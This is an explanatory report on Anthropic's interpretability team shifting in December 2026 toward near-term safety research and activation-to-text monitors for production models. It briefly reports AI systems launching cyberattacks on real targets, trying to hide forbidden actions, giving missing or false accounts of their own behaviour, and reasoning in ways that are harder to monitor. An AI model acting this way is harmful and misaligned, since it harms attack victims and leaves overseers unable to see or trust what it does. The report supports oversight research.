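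### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained how its priorities had changed. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

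One reason is that developers can rely less on a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, but the model's own account may be missing or false.

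Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its production models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
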